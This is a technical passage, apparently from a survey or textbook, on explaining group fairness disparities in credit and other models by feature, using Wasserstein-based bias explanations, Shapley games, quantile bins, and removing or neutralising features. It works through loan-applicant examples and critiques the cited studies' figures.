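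An auditor with labels can still learn from computing both kinds of distance. If the distance is large overall but small within each label, the gap follows the recorded outcomes, and the next step is to ask how those outcomes came about. For the eight applicants, the distances are larger within each label than overall. Different repayment rates cannot explain gaps between people with the same outcome, but group A has only one defaulter, which is too little evidence to conclude that the formula is at fault.

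## Explaining a distance between score distributions by feature

In the loan example, the two groups' score distributions are 7.5 points apart, and an auditor wants to know how much of that distance comes from each feature. The explanation has to start from what each feature contributes to the score, because a feature can differ greatly between the groups and still have little effect on their scores. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, by Miroshnikov and colleagues, describes a model in which one feature differs between the groups by an average of τ, and the model multiplies that feature by ε/τ. The scores then differ by an average of ε, however large τ is. If τ is 1,000 and ε is 1, a difference of 1,000 in the feature changes the score by one point.

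### A separate distance for each feature

Miroshnikov and colleagues first compute every feature's contribution to every person's score, for instance with Shapley values. For each feature, they then take the Wasserstein distance between the contributions in group A and those in group B. If $Q_{i,g}$ is the quantile function of feature i's contributions in group g, the feature's *bias explanation* is

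$$\beta_i=\int_0^1\lvert Q_{i,A}(p)-Q_{i,B}(p)\rvert\,dp.$$

The table shows the calculation for the loan applicants, with each group's contributions sorted from lowest to highest.

| Rank | x1 in A, B | Gap for x1 | x2 in A, B | Gap for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −23.75, −23.75 | 0 | 0, −10 | 10 |
| Second | −3.75, −13.75 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Third | 16.25, 6.25 | 10 | 0, 5 | −5 |
| Highest | 26.25, 16.25 | 10 | 0, 5 | −5 |
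| Average size of gap | | 7.5 | | 5 |

The two amounts sum to 12.5 points, although the scores are only 7.5 points apart. B3 and B4 each trail their counterparts in group A by 10 points on x1 and lead them by 5 on x2. In the score, the 5-point lead offsets part of the 10-point deficit, but each feature's distance includes its full gap.

The effects of two features can offset each other completely. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulate a risk score with two features, one higher on average in the first group and the other higher by the same amount in the second. Each feature has a bias explanation of about 0.17, but the distance between the groups' scores is zero. In two further simulations, each feature has the same average in both groups but a different spread. The features' effects reinforce each other when both vary more in the same group, and cancel when one varies more in the first group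 and the other in the second. The bias explanations cannot distinguish these cases because they measure how far apart the groups are in each feature's contributions but do not account for which contributions belong to the same person.

A larger simulation has five features and 20,000 people, and uses a boosted tree model as the score. Like the distance, each bias explanation splits into a part that favours the non-protected group and a part that favours the protected group.

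| Feature | Bias explanation | Favours non-protected group | Favours protected group | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0860 | 0.0799 | 0.0061 | 0.0738 |
| 2 | 0.0328 | 0 | 0.0328 | −0.0328 |
| 3 | 0.1100 | 0.1100 | 0 | 0.1100 |
| 4 | 0.0289 | 0.0169 | 0.0119 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.0584 | 0.0127 | 0.0457 | −0.0330 |
| Sum of features | 0.3161 | 0.2195 | 0.0965 | 0.1230 |
| Measured for the score | 0.1533 | 0.1533 | 0 | 0.1533 |

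The bias explanations sum to about twice the actual distance. The net amounts in the last column are also inconsistent with the reported method. A feature's net amount is the difference between its average contributions in the two groups, and Miroshnikov and colleagues report using Shapley values as the contributions. By efficiency, the net amounts should then sum to 0.1533, but they sum to 0.1230. One possible reason is that the figures come from *partial dependence*, which the same researchers use in their smaller examples and which does not satisfy efficiency. A feature's partial dependence is the average score when the feature keeps the person's value and all other features take values from the data.

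With partial dependence, the features' amounts can also add up to less than the distance. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives a model xz + y + z and two samples of three people. In both samples, each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once, but in different combinations, so the scores are 3, 8 and 15 in one sample and 6, 8 and 9 in the other. The Wasserstein distance is 3 points, but every feature's partial dependence has the same distribution in both samples, so every bias explanation is zero.

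### A Shapley game over sets of features

To make the amounts add up, Miroshnikov and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the distance itself. For a set S of features, let $E_S$ be the joint contribution of those features to a person's score. The value of the set is the distance between the groups in that joint contribution:

$$v(S)=W_1\bigl(E_S\mid A,\;E_S\mid B\bigr).$$

The value is 0 with no features and equals the distance between the groups' score distributions with all of them. The Shapley values of this *bias game* therefore sum to that distance, by the efficiency property.

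In the loan example, the value is 7.5 for x1 alone, 5 for x2 alone and 7.5 for both. If x1 comes first, it adds 7.5 and x2 adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it adds 5 and x1 adds 2.5. The averages over the two orders are 5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2.

The researchers also define a game for each part of the distance. The results for the eight applicants are as follows.

| Quantity divided | x1 | x2 | Sum |
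|---|---|---|---|
| Part that favours group A | 6.25 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Part that favours group B | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Distance (sum of the parts) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Net disparity (difference of the parts) | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

Group A is ahead at every rank, so the distance equals the net disparity, but the game divides the total between the features differently for each measure. Feature x2 helps group A at the lowest rank and group B at the higher ones. These effects cancel in the net version, whereas the distance version counts both as disparity whenever x2 enters first. An auditor who reports "2.5 points from x2" should say which version produced the figure, because fixing x2 at its average for everyone would leave the distance at 7.5. Fixing x1 at its average would lower it to 5.

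The game also works with other distances, and the choice can reverse the result. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the values are 0.25 for x1 alone, 0.5 for x2 alone and 0.25 for both, so the Shapley formula assigns 0 to x1 and 0.25 to x2. This distance measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions and ignores how many points separate the groups. As a result, x2's modest contributions, which are zero for everyone in group A, count as more unequal than x1's larger ones.

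### The cost of the bias game

The bias game needs a value for every set of features. A model with 100 features has about 10³⁰ sets, too many to evaluate. Miroshnikov and colleagues propose bundling strongly related features and treating each bundle as one player. With 100 features in 10 bundles, there are 1,024 sets. For a tolerance of 0.01, they suggest using 10,000 people and combining each with 10,000 background records, which requires roughly 100 billion model evaluations. They consider this feasible because many machines can share the work.

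Bundling also helps when the bundles are independent of one another, because splicing in values from the background data then gives the same answer as conditional Shapley values, which fill in only plausible values. The auditor no longer has to choose between the two rules, but learns only what each bundle contributes. For example, a bundle of income, debt and credit limit would not show which of the three matters most.

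A faster version of the game defines the joint contribution of a set as the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values. Once the software has stored those values, it doesn't need to run the model again. For each set, it adds the members' values and sorts the totals within each group. A model with 20 features still requires about a million sorts, but sorting is much faster than running the model on spliced inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues used this version for their five-feature model. They leave approximations of the full game to later research.

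### Marital status in the census data

The method's main application uses the Adult dataset. Miroshnikov and colleagues removed sex, race, age and country of origin from the inputs, along with relationship status, which reveals sex. They trained a gradient boosting model on the remaining seven features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The distance between men's and women's scores was 0.19, and nearly all of it favoured men.

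In the bias explanations, here based on partial dependence, marital status had a value of about 0.12, much higher than any other feature. These values need not add up to the distance of 0.19, so 0.12 is not a share of it. The researchers also measured the distance separately by marital status to see where the disparity arose. It was negligible among people who had never married and substantial among those who were or had been married.

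They then retrained the model without marital status.

| | With marital status | Without marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between men's and women's scores | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AUC on test data | 0.918 | 0.855 |
| Log loss on test data (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.363 |

The distance fell by 0.09, not 0.12, and the bias explanations of the remaining features rose slightly as the new model relied on them more. Accuracy also fell considerably. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that dropping a feature may not reduce the distance if other features can substitute for it.

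An alternative is to keep the model and fix the feature at one reference value for everybody. Which features to fix depends on the net amounts, and ranking features by total size is a poor guide. If a model favours men overall but one feature favours women, that feature may have a large bias explanation, yet fixing it would widen the gap.

*Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021), a companion paper, compares the features to opponents in a tug-of-war. It proposes compressing or stretching the values of the few most influential features until their effects balance, then recalibrating the scores. The researchers worked for a lender, and US credit law gave them a reason to take this approach. The law bars lenders from using protected attributes in their models and, outside mortgage lending, from collecting some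 of them. A lender's compliance office may estimate race from surname and address to assess fairness, but it cannot pass the estimates to the people who build the model, although it can give them a list of features.

### Average scores within quantile bins

Ghosh and colleagues take a simpler route with QDD. They sort each group's scores, cut each group into the same number of equally filled bins, and compare average scores bin by bin:

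$$\mathrm{QDD}_b=E[S\mid A,b]-E[S\mid B,b].$$

With ten bins, the lowest-scoring tenth of group A is compared with the lowest-scoring tenth of group B, and so on up the scale. The result is in the units of the score, and its sign shows which group scores higher.

The attribution to feature i is the difference between its average contributions in the two halves of the bin:

$$\mathrm{QDD}_{b,i}=E[\phi_i\mid A,b]-E[\phi_i\mid B,b].$$

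These amounts add up exactly. Every score equals a baseline $\phi_0$ plus the person's feature contributions, so replacing each average score in the definition gives

$$\mathrm{QDD}_b=\Bigl(\phi_0+\sum_i E[\phi_i\mid A,b]\Bigr)-\Bigl(\phi_0+\sum_i E[\phi_i\mid B,b]\Bigr)=\sum_i\mathrm{QDD}_{b,i}.$$

The baseline cancels because it is the same for everyone. If an auditor instead explained each person's score relative to their own group's average, the baselines in the loan example would be 67.5 and 60. With one bin, both features would then receive zero, leaving the entire 7.5-point gap unexplained.

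The formula works with any attribution method that satisfies efficiency, including integrated gradients with a single baseline input. With one bin, it subtracts one group's average contributions from the other's, which Begley and colleagues' sum rule had already justified. The bins are new, and the loan applicant example shows what they add.

| Bins | People compared | QDD | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
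| One | Everyone | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Two | Lower half | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Two | Upper half | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Four | A1 and B1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Four | A2 and B2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Four | A3 and B3 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Four | A4 and B4 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

With one bin, x2 appears irrelevant. With two bins, x2 lowers group B's scores in the lower half and raises them in the upper half. With four bins, the lower half splits in two, and x2 explains the whole gap between A1 and B1 but none of the gap between A2 and B2. A lender who refuses only the lowest-scoring applicants would need to know about x2's effect on low scores, which the one-bin figure doesn't show.

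An earlier version of the FairCanary paper used ten bins to track how a model's predictions of internet use for one gender changed between 2018 and 2019 in survey data from Luxembourg. Most of the change was in the top bin, which a single average would not have shown. Ghosh and colleagues suggested that a few very heavy users might explain it.

### From quantile bins to the Wasserstein distance

QDD also leads to an exact attribution of the Wasserstein distance. If every bin contains one person from each group, the bins are the pairs of equally ranked people that define the distance, and the average absolute QDD over the bins equals the distance. With wider bins, gaps in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, so the average is the same or smaller. For example, if one group scores 40 and 60 and the other scores 30 and 70, two bins give QDDs of 10 and −10, so the average absolute QDD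 is 10, which equals the Wasserstein distance. A single bin gives a QDD of 0 because the two gaps cancel.

An auditor can therefore reverse the signs of the attributions in every bin where group B is ahead, and average over all B bins:

$$\frac1B\sum_b\lvert\mathrm{QDD}_b\rvert=\sum_i\;\frac1B\sum_b\operatorname{sign}(\mathrm{QDD}_b)\,\mathrm{QDD}_{b,i}.$$

With one pair per bin, the left-hand side is the Wasserstein distance. The right-hand side needs only one set of Shapley values and no game over feature sets. For the loan applicants, group A is ahead in every pair, so no signs change and the distance divides into 7.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, compared with 5 and 2.5 in the bias game. Both divisions add up to the full distance, but the game also uses the distance between the groups on x2 alone, which the pairwise calculation does not include.

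A feature can receive a nonzero amount within a bin even when it has the same distribution in both groups, because the bins sort people by the score that the auditor wants to explain. Suppose the score is u + w. Group A has u values of 0, 0, 10 and 10, with w always 0. Group B has the same u values, but for each value of u, one person has a w of −15 and the other has a w of 15. In the lower half of the scores, u averages 0 in group A and 5 in group B, so u receives −5. In the upper half it receives 5. The low scorers in group A have a low u, whereas those in group B have a low w. The bin amounts correctly describe how people of equal rank reached their scores, but they are not evidence that the groups differ in u.

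### The salary case study

Ghosh and colleagues tested QDD on a simulated model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job applicants a day. They introduced a bug that recorded all women as lacking a postgraduate degree. QDD fell from $156 to −$8,677, where negative values mean lower predicted salaries for women. For comparison, they computed two metrics based on selection rates, each at three salary thresholds.

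A measure in dollars suits this example because a selection-rate metric changes only when the bug moves a woman's predicted salary from above the threshold to below it. If her prediction falls from $110,000 to $90,000, the selection rate changes at a threshold of $100,000 but not at $80,000. QDD includes the $20,000 drop in both cases.

The case study provides less support for quantile bins, however, because it used only one bin. QDD with one bin is the difference between the groups' average scores. This metric succeeded in the case study, but FairCanary's own comparison of metrics had ruled it out. The comparison lists "mean difference" as another name for demographic parity, a family it marks "no" for both continuous output and explanation.

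Using a single bin loses little information for this bug, because it lowers some women's salaries and raises nobody's, so there are no opposite gaps to cancel out. A bug that raised some women's salaries and lowered others' would have tested the bins better. Attribution was also easy here because the bug changed only one input.

The comparison with selection rates depends on the level at which each metric raises an alert, and Ghosh and colleagues chose the 20 per cent level for the difference in selection rates. In the data they describe, 20 per cent of applicants have a postgraduate degree. The bug could then change the decision for at most 20 per cent of women, so it could widen the difference in selection rates by at most 20 percentage points. A difference that started near zero could not exceed the alert level at any selection threshold.

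The same shares do not fit the reported fall in QDD. A postgraduate degree adds $20,000 to the predicted salary, so if 20 per cent of women lose that amount, their average falls by $4,000 and QDD should end up near −$3,800. The reported fall is $8,833, which would require 44 per cent of women to have had the degree, or the degree to add about $44,000. With 20,000 applicants a day, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Either the simulation used settings other than those described, or the bug affected something else.

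The basic result holds despite the mismatch, since a fall of $4,000 would still stand out against an initial gap of $156. But the mismatch makes the comparison with the selection-rate metrics hard to interpret, because those metrics would also give different results if the bug affected 44 per cent of women instead of 20.

### The claim of speed

FairCanary's full title describes its explanations as "rapid", but the paper supports this by counting calculations and reports no running times. QDD, like the method of Begley and colleagues, needs only one set of attributions for all groupings, whereas Ghosh and colleagues say that the method of Miroshnikov and colleagues must recompute its attributions for every pair of groups.

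The count is right for QDD but too high for the separate distances for each feature. Those distances also start from one set of contributions, and comparing another pair of groups only requires sorting the stored numbers again. Even in the bias game, the choice of groups affects only the distances, not a person's joint contribution for a set of features. QDD's advantage is that it avoids the exponential number of feature sets, which is a large saving for models with many features, even when there are only two groups.

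### Gradients and aligned samples

Shanbhag and colleagues, a group that included two of FairCanary's authors, had already worked on a more general method for explaining *prediction drift*, a change in the distribution of a model's predictions between two sets of data. In their example, a lender reaches its quarterly loan target within a month because the applicants differ from those in the training data. The two sets can also be two groups of people, in which case the drift is a disparity.

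Shanbhag and colleagues' *GroupShapley* method pairs each person in one sample with a counterpart in the other. To remove a feature, it replaces each person's value with their counterpart's, runs the model, and measures the distance from the reference sample. The Shapley formula then divides the distance among the features. If the loan applicants are paired by rank, with group B as the reference, the method attributes 5 to x1 and 2.5 to x2, as in the bias game. The method needs no background data, but the samples must be the same size, so Shanbhag and colleagues recommend averaging the results over repeated random subsamples.

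*GroupIG* replaces the Shapley formula with integrated gradients. It moves the whole reference sample in a straight line towards the other sample and adds up each feature's effect on the distance along the path. For the loan applicants, this gives 7.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. Because all features move together, group A's member of each pair keeps the higher score throughout, and x2's effects in opposite directions cancel. The two methods come from the same paper and were applied to the same distance and pairs, but only the Shapley-based one gives x2 a nonzero contribution.

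Like ordinary integrated gradients, GroupIG does not work with decision trees, which excludes many credit models. It also needs a distance that changes smoothly with the scores, and several distances do not. A tiny change in one score usually leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same. It also leaves the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences on binned scores unchanged, unless the score crosses the edge of a bin. The gradients of all three are therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot show which features contribute to the distance. An auditor would have to smooth the score distributions first, and the attributions would depend on the amount of smoothing. The Wasserstein distance has useful gradients without this step, since it normally changes in proportion to a small change in a score.

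Shanbhag and colleagues also list properties that a measure of drift might have, two of which are incompatible. A *symmetric* measure gives the same value whichever sample comes first, and a *directional* one changes sign when the samples are swapped, so only a measure that is always zero could be both. The Wasserstein distance is symmetric and QDD is directional. To report which group became worse off, a monitoring system needs a directional measure or the signed parts of the Wasserstein distance.

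### Distances between groups of inputs

*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) attributes the Wasserstein distance between two datasets to their features. Its method, WaX, compares the inputs directly and involves no prediction model. It first pairs records from the two datasets so that they are as close as possible overall, and holds this pairing fixed. It then divides the distance among the pairs, giving more to pairs that are farther apart, and divides each pair's share among the features according to how much the two records differ on each. The features' amounts always add up to the distance.

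For the simplest version, which averages absolute differences, feature i receives

$$R_i=\sum_{k,l}\gamma_{kl}\,\lvert x_{ki}-y_{li}\rvert,$$

where $\gamma_{kl}$ is the share of the total that the pairing assigns to records k and l. An auditor could apply this to the loan applicants after converting each feature into score points, by multiplying x1 by 10 and x2 by 5. The result is 7.5 for x1 and 5 for x2. These are the same amounts as the separate distances for each feature, but they now sum correctly to a total of 12.5, the distance between the groups' inputs. The scores are only 7.5 apart because opposite differences in the inputs cancel when the formula adds them up. WaX is therefore exact about a quantity that may not be the one the auditor measured.

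A fixed pairing carries over more directly to scores. For single numbers, matching people by rank minimizes the total distance between paired scores. Splitting each pair's score difference among the features then gives the signed QDD attributions when each bin holds one pair.

Naumann and colleagues tested WaX on six datasets with five versions of the distance. They ranked the features by importance, then compared the distance left after keeping only the top features with the distance left after removing them. WaX came first or tied for first in almost every case. But for the Wasserstein-1 distance with straight-line distances between records, averaging the differences within pairs did equally well on all six datasets. Ranking features by the difference in group means was nearly as good on two datasets, but on one with robot sensor data it scored 0.06 against 1.48 for WaX. QDD with one bin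 can detect only differences in means, so it too can miss almost everything that separates two groups.

A second test used measurements taken at different hours of the same day, so the researchers knew which records belonged together. They hid this information from WaX and checked whether it could recover how much each feature had changed. On air quality data, WaX did better than the simpler methods. On electricity data, it did slightly worse at every time gap than assigning all features equal importance, because the pairing that put records closest together overall was not the true one. Fairness audits have no true pairing to recover, so matching A3 with B3 by rank is a convention that makes the arithmetic exact.

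## What a feature-level explanation of a disparity establishes

An auditor who finds that x1 accounts for the whole 7.5-point gap between the loan applicants cannot conclude from that alone that x1 causes the gap or that dropping it would help. Both conclusions need further premises, and the auditor can confirm only some of them by running the model.

### From carrying a disparity to causing it

"x1 causes the gap" can mean that the lender's formula would produce no gap if everyone had the same x1. Whether that is true depends on the metric. If an auditor sets x1 to its average for all eight applicants, everyone in group A scores 63.75, while group B scores 53.75, 63.75, 68.75 and 68.75. The mean scores are equal, so in this sense x1 causes the gap in means. But the Wasserstein distance is still 5 points, even though matching people by rank had attributed all of the original distance to x1.

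The claim can also be about the applicants' lives, for instance that raising group B's incomes would close the gap. Supporting that claim requires a causal model of the kind that counterfactual fairness needs, to predict what else would change. If x1 is income and x2 reflects savings, higher incomes would probably raise x2 too, and the scores would rise by more than the formula's weight on x1 implies.

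In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further and argue that no explanation computed after training can certify that a model reasons fairly, because observational data do not determine the effects of interventions without causal assumptions. This is right for claims about the applicants but too broad for claims about the formula, because an auditor can carry out the intervention by changing an input and rerunning the model.

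The advice to drop x1 needs yet another premise, that the next model will not rebuild the gap from the remaining features.

### The suppression experiment

Begley and colleagues tested what happens when a developer targets the explanation instead of the disparity. They retrained their neural network for the Adult income data with a penalty for the influence of sex on its output. Earlier researchers had used the same technique to show that a developer can hide the importance of a protected attribute while barely changing a model's predictions.

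The retrained network no longer used sex, and its attribution for sex fell to zero. Yet it predicted the same outcome as before for more than 98 per cent of the people in the test data, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions for marital status and relationship status rose because the network now relied on them in place of sex.

The zero attribution for sex correctly describes the network, but an auditor who looked only at that figure would think the problem solved. Checking the sum of the attributions prevents this mistake, because the sum still equals the gap in average predicted probability, however the amounts shift between features.

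Begley and colleagues conclude that nobody can reduce the sum without making the model satisfy demographic parity. This is too strong, because they define parity as predictions being independent of sex, and men and women can have the same average prediction but different distributions.

The fixed sum also does not protect the individual amounts from manipulation. The total depends on the model's output for real people, but its division among features depends on the output for spliced applicants, some of whom resemble nobody in the data. A developer trying to mislead an auditor could build a model that detects such inputs and ignores the sensitive features when scoring them. The survey by Popoola and Sheppard cites several demonstrations that SHAP can be manipulated to hide discrimination. In such a case, an auditor can trust the total if the model behaves normally on the real records, but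 cannot trust the amounts assigned to individual features.

### Correlated features and the choice of Shapley value

Even when a model was not built to mislead, *marginal* and *conditional* Shapley values attribute different amounts to its features. The values calculated for the loan applicants are marginal. Conditional values fill in missing features only from people who match on the known features.

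Suppose a second lender records two features, income (1 if high, 0 if low) and district. Everyone in group A lives in the north and everyone in group B in the south, and the groups are equally large. Three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B have a high income. The score is 40 + 20 × income, and the lender ignores the district. The average score is 55 for group A and 45 for group B.

Under the conditional rule, learning a northerner's district first raises the expected score from 50 to 55, because northerners tend to have high incomes. Learning the district after income adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the district contributes 2.5 points for a northerner and −2.5 for a southerner. The two rules divide the 10-point gap as follows.

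| Rule | Income | District | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Conditional | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both rows add up exactly, so we cannot use efficiency to choose between them. The next table shows what would happen if the lender acted on either explanation. In the last row, the lender retrains without income, and the new model gives each district the average of its old scores.

| Change | Gap in average score | Gap in selection rate at a threshold of 50 |
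|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.50 |
| Treat everyone as living in one district | 10 | 0.50 |
| Treat everyone as having the same income | 0 | 0 |
| Drop income and retrain | 10 | 1.00 |

The marginal values correctly predict the second and third rows but not the last, in which dropping the feature that accounted for the whole gap doubles the gap in selection rates. The conditional values give some indication of this danger because they reflect that the district can stand in for income, but they wrongly imply that ignoring the district would reduce the disparity now. Begley and colleagues call the conditional rule more natural but use the marginal one because it is more common.

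A value of zero under both rules does not show that the score is independent of a protected attribute. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a feature x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is x², and the score is a multiple of x. The model does not use the attribute, so the attribute's marginal value is zero. Its conditional value is also zero, because positive and negative values of x cancel, which makes the average score the same for every value of the attribute. Yet the score determines the attribute exactly.

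Averaging over the wrong set of people can also hide a feature's influence. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Babaei and colleagues, 2025) reports that race seemed to have little influence on a model of US mortgage decisions across all applications, but a strong influence among applications for large loans.

### Removing a feature or fixing its value

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) compared two remedies in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. The first removes a feature and retrains the model. The second, which they call neutralising, keeps the model and fixes the feature at one value for everybody. They used 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women, and tested whether men and women had equal approval rates.

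One decision tree, trained without sex as an input, passed the test with a p-value of 0.53. A second tree, trained on the same data and features with slightly different settings, failed with a p-value of 0.02. A list of features would leave out causes such as these settings, even though changing them would also have removed the evidence of a disparity in the second tree.

To find the features involved, Hurlin and colleagues set one feature at a time to the same value for every applicant and reran the test. Six features counted as candidates because at least one value raised the p-value above 0.05. Five were clearly associated with default, with sex or with both. The sixth, whether the applicant had a telephone, was only weakly associated with either, so a search for obvious proxies would probably have missed it.

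The table compares the remedies for the second tree, which had an AUC of 0.839 before any change. For neutralising, it shows the most accurate value that passed.

| Feature | Removed: p-value | Removed: AUC | Neutralised: p-value | Neutralised: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.102 | 0.838 | 0.520 | 0.833 |
| Credit history | 0.046 | 0.834 | 0.360 | 0.810 |
| Loan duration | 0.646 | 0.802 | 0.428 | 0.741 |
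| Loan purpose | 0.026 | 0.780 | 0.091 | 0.822 |
| Savings | 0.033 | 0.713 | 0.515 | 0.821 |
| Account status | 0.988 | 0.673 | 0.073 | 0.742 |

Removing credit history, loan purpose or savings did not fix the problem. Hurlin and colleagues explain that a retrained model tends to rely on other features that correlate with the removed one, as the second lender's model did with the district. Removing a feature can still help, as it did with marital status in the Adult data.

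The researchers conclude that neutralising a feature outperforms retraining without it, but their comparison favours neutralising. They chose as candidates only features that passed when neutralised, and they could try many values for each one, whereas removal allowed one attempt per feature. Removal passed in three cases, and in two of them, telephone and loan duration, it also gave the more accurate model. The results are better evidence that removal is unreliable than that neutralising is superior.

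A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a gap has closed, either. The results for removing credit history (0.046) and neutralising account status (0.073) fall on opposite sides of 0.05 but provide similar evidence. The researchers also fitted and tested these models on the same loans, though they later tried neutralising on 25,983 credit card clients in Taiwan and held out a third of them for testing. Giving everyone the same value for a previous payment let one model pass, and its AUC fell only from 0.770 to 0.767.

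Neutralising is practical for auditors because it doesn't require retraining, and bank validation teams and regulators usually have to assess a model as it stands. But a lender that neutralises must treat some applicants as if their records were different, and the number of loans it grants will change unless it adjusts the threshold.

### Comparing explanations between groups

The methods described so far use attributions to explain a gap in outputs. Other research treats a difference between the groups' explanations as itself a form of unfairness. Explanations can differ between groups even when outputs do not, so an auditor should not report measures of this difference as explanations of an output gap.

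Mougan and colleagues say that a model achieves equal treatment if a person's full set of Shapley values is statistically independent of their group. The score is the sum of these values plus a constant, so equal treatment makes the score independent of group too. However, a score can be independent of group even when the model does not achieve equal treatment. To test for equal treatment, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict people's group from their Shapley values. An AUC clearly above 0.5 is evidence that the values depend on group.

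The first test used simulated data in which one feature correlated with the group but had no bearing on the outcome. An inspector trained on the raw features falsely detected a disparity, while one trained on Shapley values had an AUC near 0.5. On US census data, with a model that predicts income, inspectors distinguished racial groups better from Shapley values than from predictions. Education contributed strongly to the difference and weekly working hours much less. The higher AUC is expected, since the Shapley values contain all the information in the prediction and more. The results are more informative for the pairs of groups where the inspector found a difference in the Shapley values but not in the predictions.

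The name "equal treatment" is misleading. The first lender applies one formula to everybody, yet it fails the definition because x2 contributes nothing to any score in group A and between −10 and 5 points in group B. Any model that uses income generally fails if incomes differ between the groups. The test can also miss violations, because Mougan and colleagues mainly use logistic regression as the inspector, and it could not detect a difference where two features match in one group and differ in the other.

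**Stability of explanations.** In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) ask whether one group receives less reliable explanations than another. They explain a person's prediction with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one near that person's inputs, and average the two explanations. They then add small random changes to the inputs, replace some features with a baseline such as the average, and recompute the explanation. If Δ is the total change in the attributions, the stability for that trial is 1/(1 + Δ). The metric, *group-level explanation stability disparity*, is the difference between the groups' average stabilities.

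Popoola and Sheppard calculated it on four datasets, using samples of 100 people. A neural network trained to hide group membership had differences of 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.002 to 0.01 for a logistic regression trained on reweighted data. They attribute the larger differences to the network's complexity. On recidivism data, a second network had an equalized odds gap of only 0.001, but its explanations were significantly less stable for one group than for the other.

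The results of the significance tests on the recidivism data also depend heavily on the explanation method. The table gives the p-value for a difference in stability between the groups.

| Explanation method | Reweighted logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Average of the two | 0.27 | 0.002 |

An auditor would clear both models using SHAP but flag both using LIME. Popoola and Sheppard recommend the average because it exposes disparities that a single method misses. It exposed the disparity that SHAP missed in the network, but hid the one that LIME had found in the logistic regression.

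A difference in the stability of explanations between groups need not come from the model's complexity. In the first lender's formula, replacing both features with their averages sets all SHAP values to zero. This changes the attributions by 17.5 points for the average member of group A and by 20 for the average member of group B. Group B's explanations are less stable because its members are less typical.

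**Cancellation.** Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure how far opposing contributions hide one another. Among people with the same outcome label, they take the difference between a group's average contribution and everyone's, feature by feature. These differences add up to the difference in average score. The *cancellation ratio* is

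$$C=1-\frac{|\text{sum of the differences}|}{\text{sum of their absolute values}}.$$

It is 0 if all the differences have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. It is 1 for the selection rates of the eight loan applicants at a threshold of 70, where x1 contributes +0.094 to the gap and x2 contributes −0.094.

The researchers trained 960 models to detect skin cancer and glaucoma in medical images, penalizing the gap in outputs, the differences in contributions, or both. The table gives ranges over two datasets and three kinds of output penalty, for models selected for low error-rate gaps at similar accuracy.

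| | Output penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation ratio | 0.63 to 0.83 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Equalized odds gap (percentage points) | 5.5 to 8.3 | 3.7 to 7.2 |

In every pairing, the second penalty reduced the equalized odds gap by 9 to 39 per cent, and balanced accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points. The size of these reductions is uncertain because the researchers selected the models and thresholds on the test data. The combined penalties also did better in a comparison at a fixed threshold, without that selection.

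The cancellation ratio is harder to interpret. The features here are internal variables that a neural network computes from an image, and the network can be rewritten with different ones without changing its outputs. One rewriting puts the entire score into a single variable, which makes the ratio 0. This problem largely disappears with named inputs such as income and debt, where a high ratio is a reason for an auditor to examine the individual contributions. Whether the cancellation is objectionable depends on which inputs cancel. Income offsets debt in ordinary credit scoring, but the corrected network of Begley and colleagues used sex to offset marital status.

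### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation of a disparity could be useful without proving anything about causes, if it leads people to decide more fairly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports an experiment on this with 48 non-experts in the United States, 12 each of black men, black women, white men and white women. They read profiles based on the COMPAS data and decided whether to grant parole. They did this with no help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart, in varying order. The chart showed how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and how much each feature contributed to the bias.

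The experiment used simulated recommendations and charts. The recommendations were right half of the time, and the bias figures were randomly generated. The experiment could therefore test whether seeing such a chart changes behaviour, but not whether accurate attributions help.

For each participant, the researchers measured the absolute difference in accuracy between black and white candidates, and between men and women. The row for chance is calculated for someone who is right 60 per cent of the time about every group.

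| | No help | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

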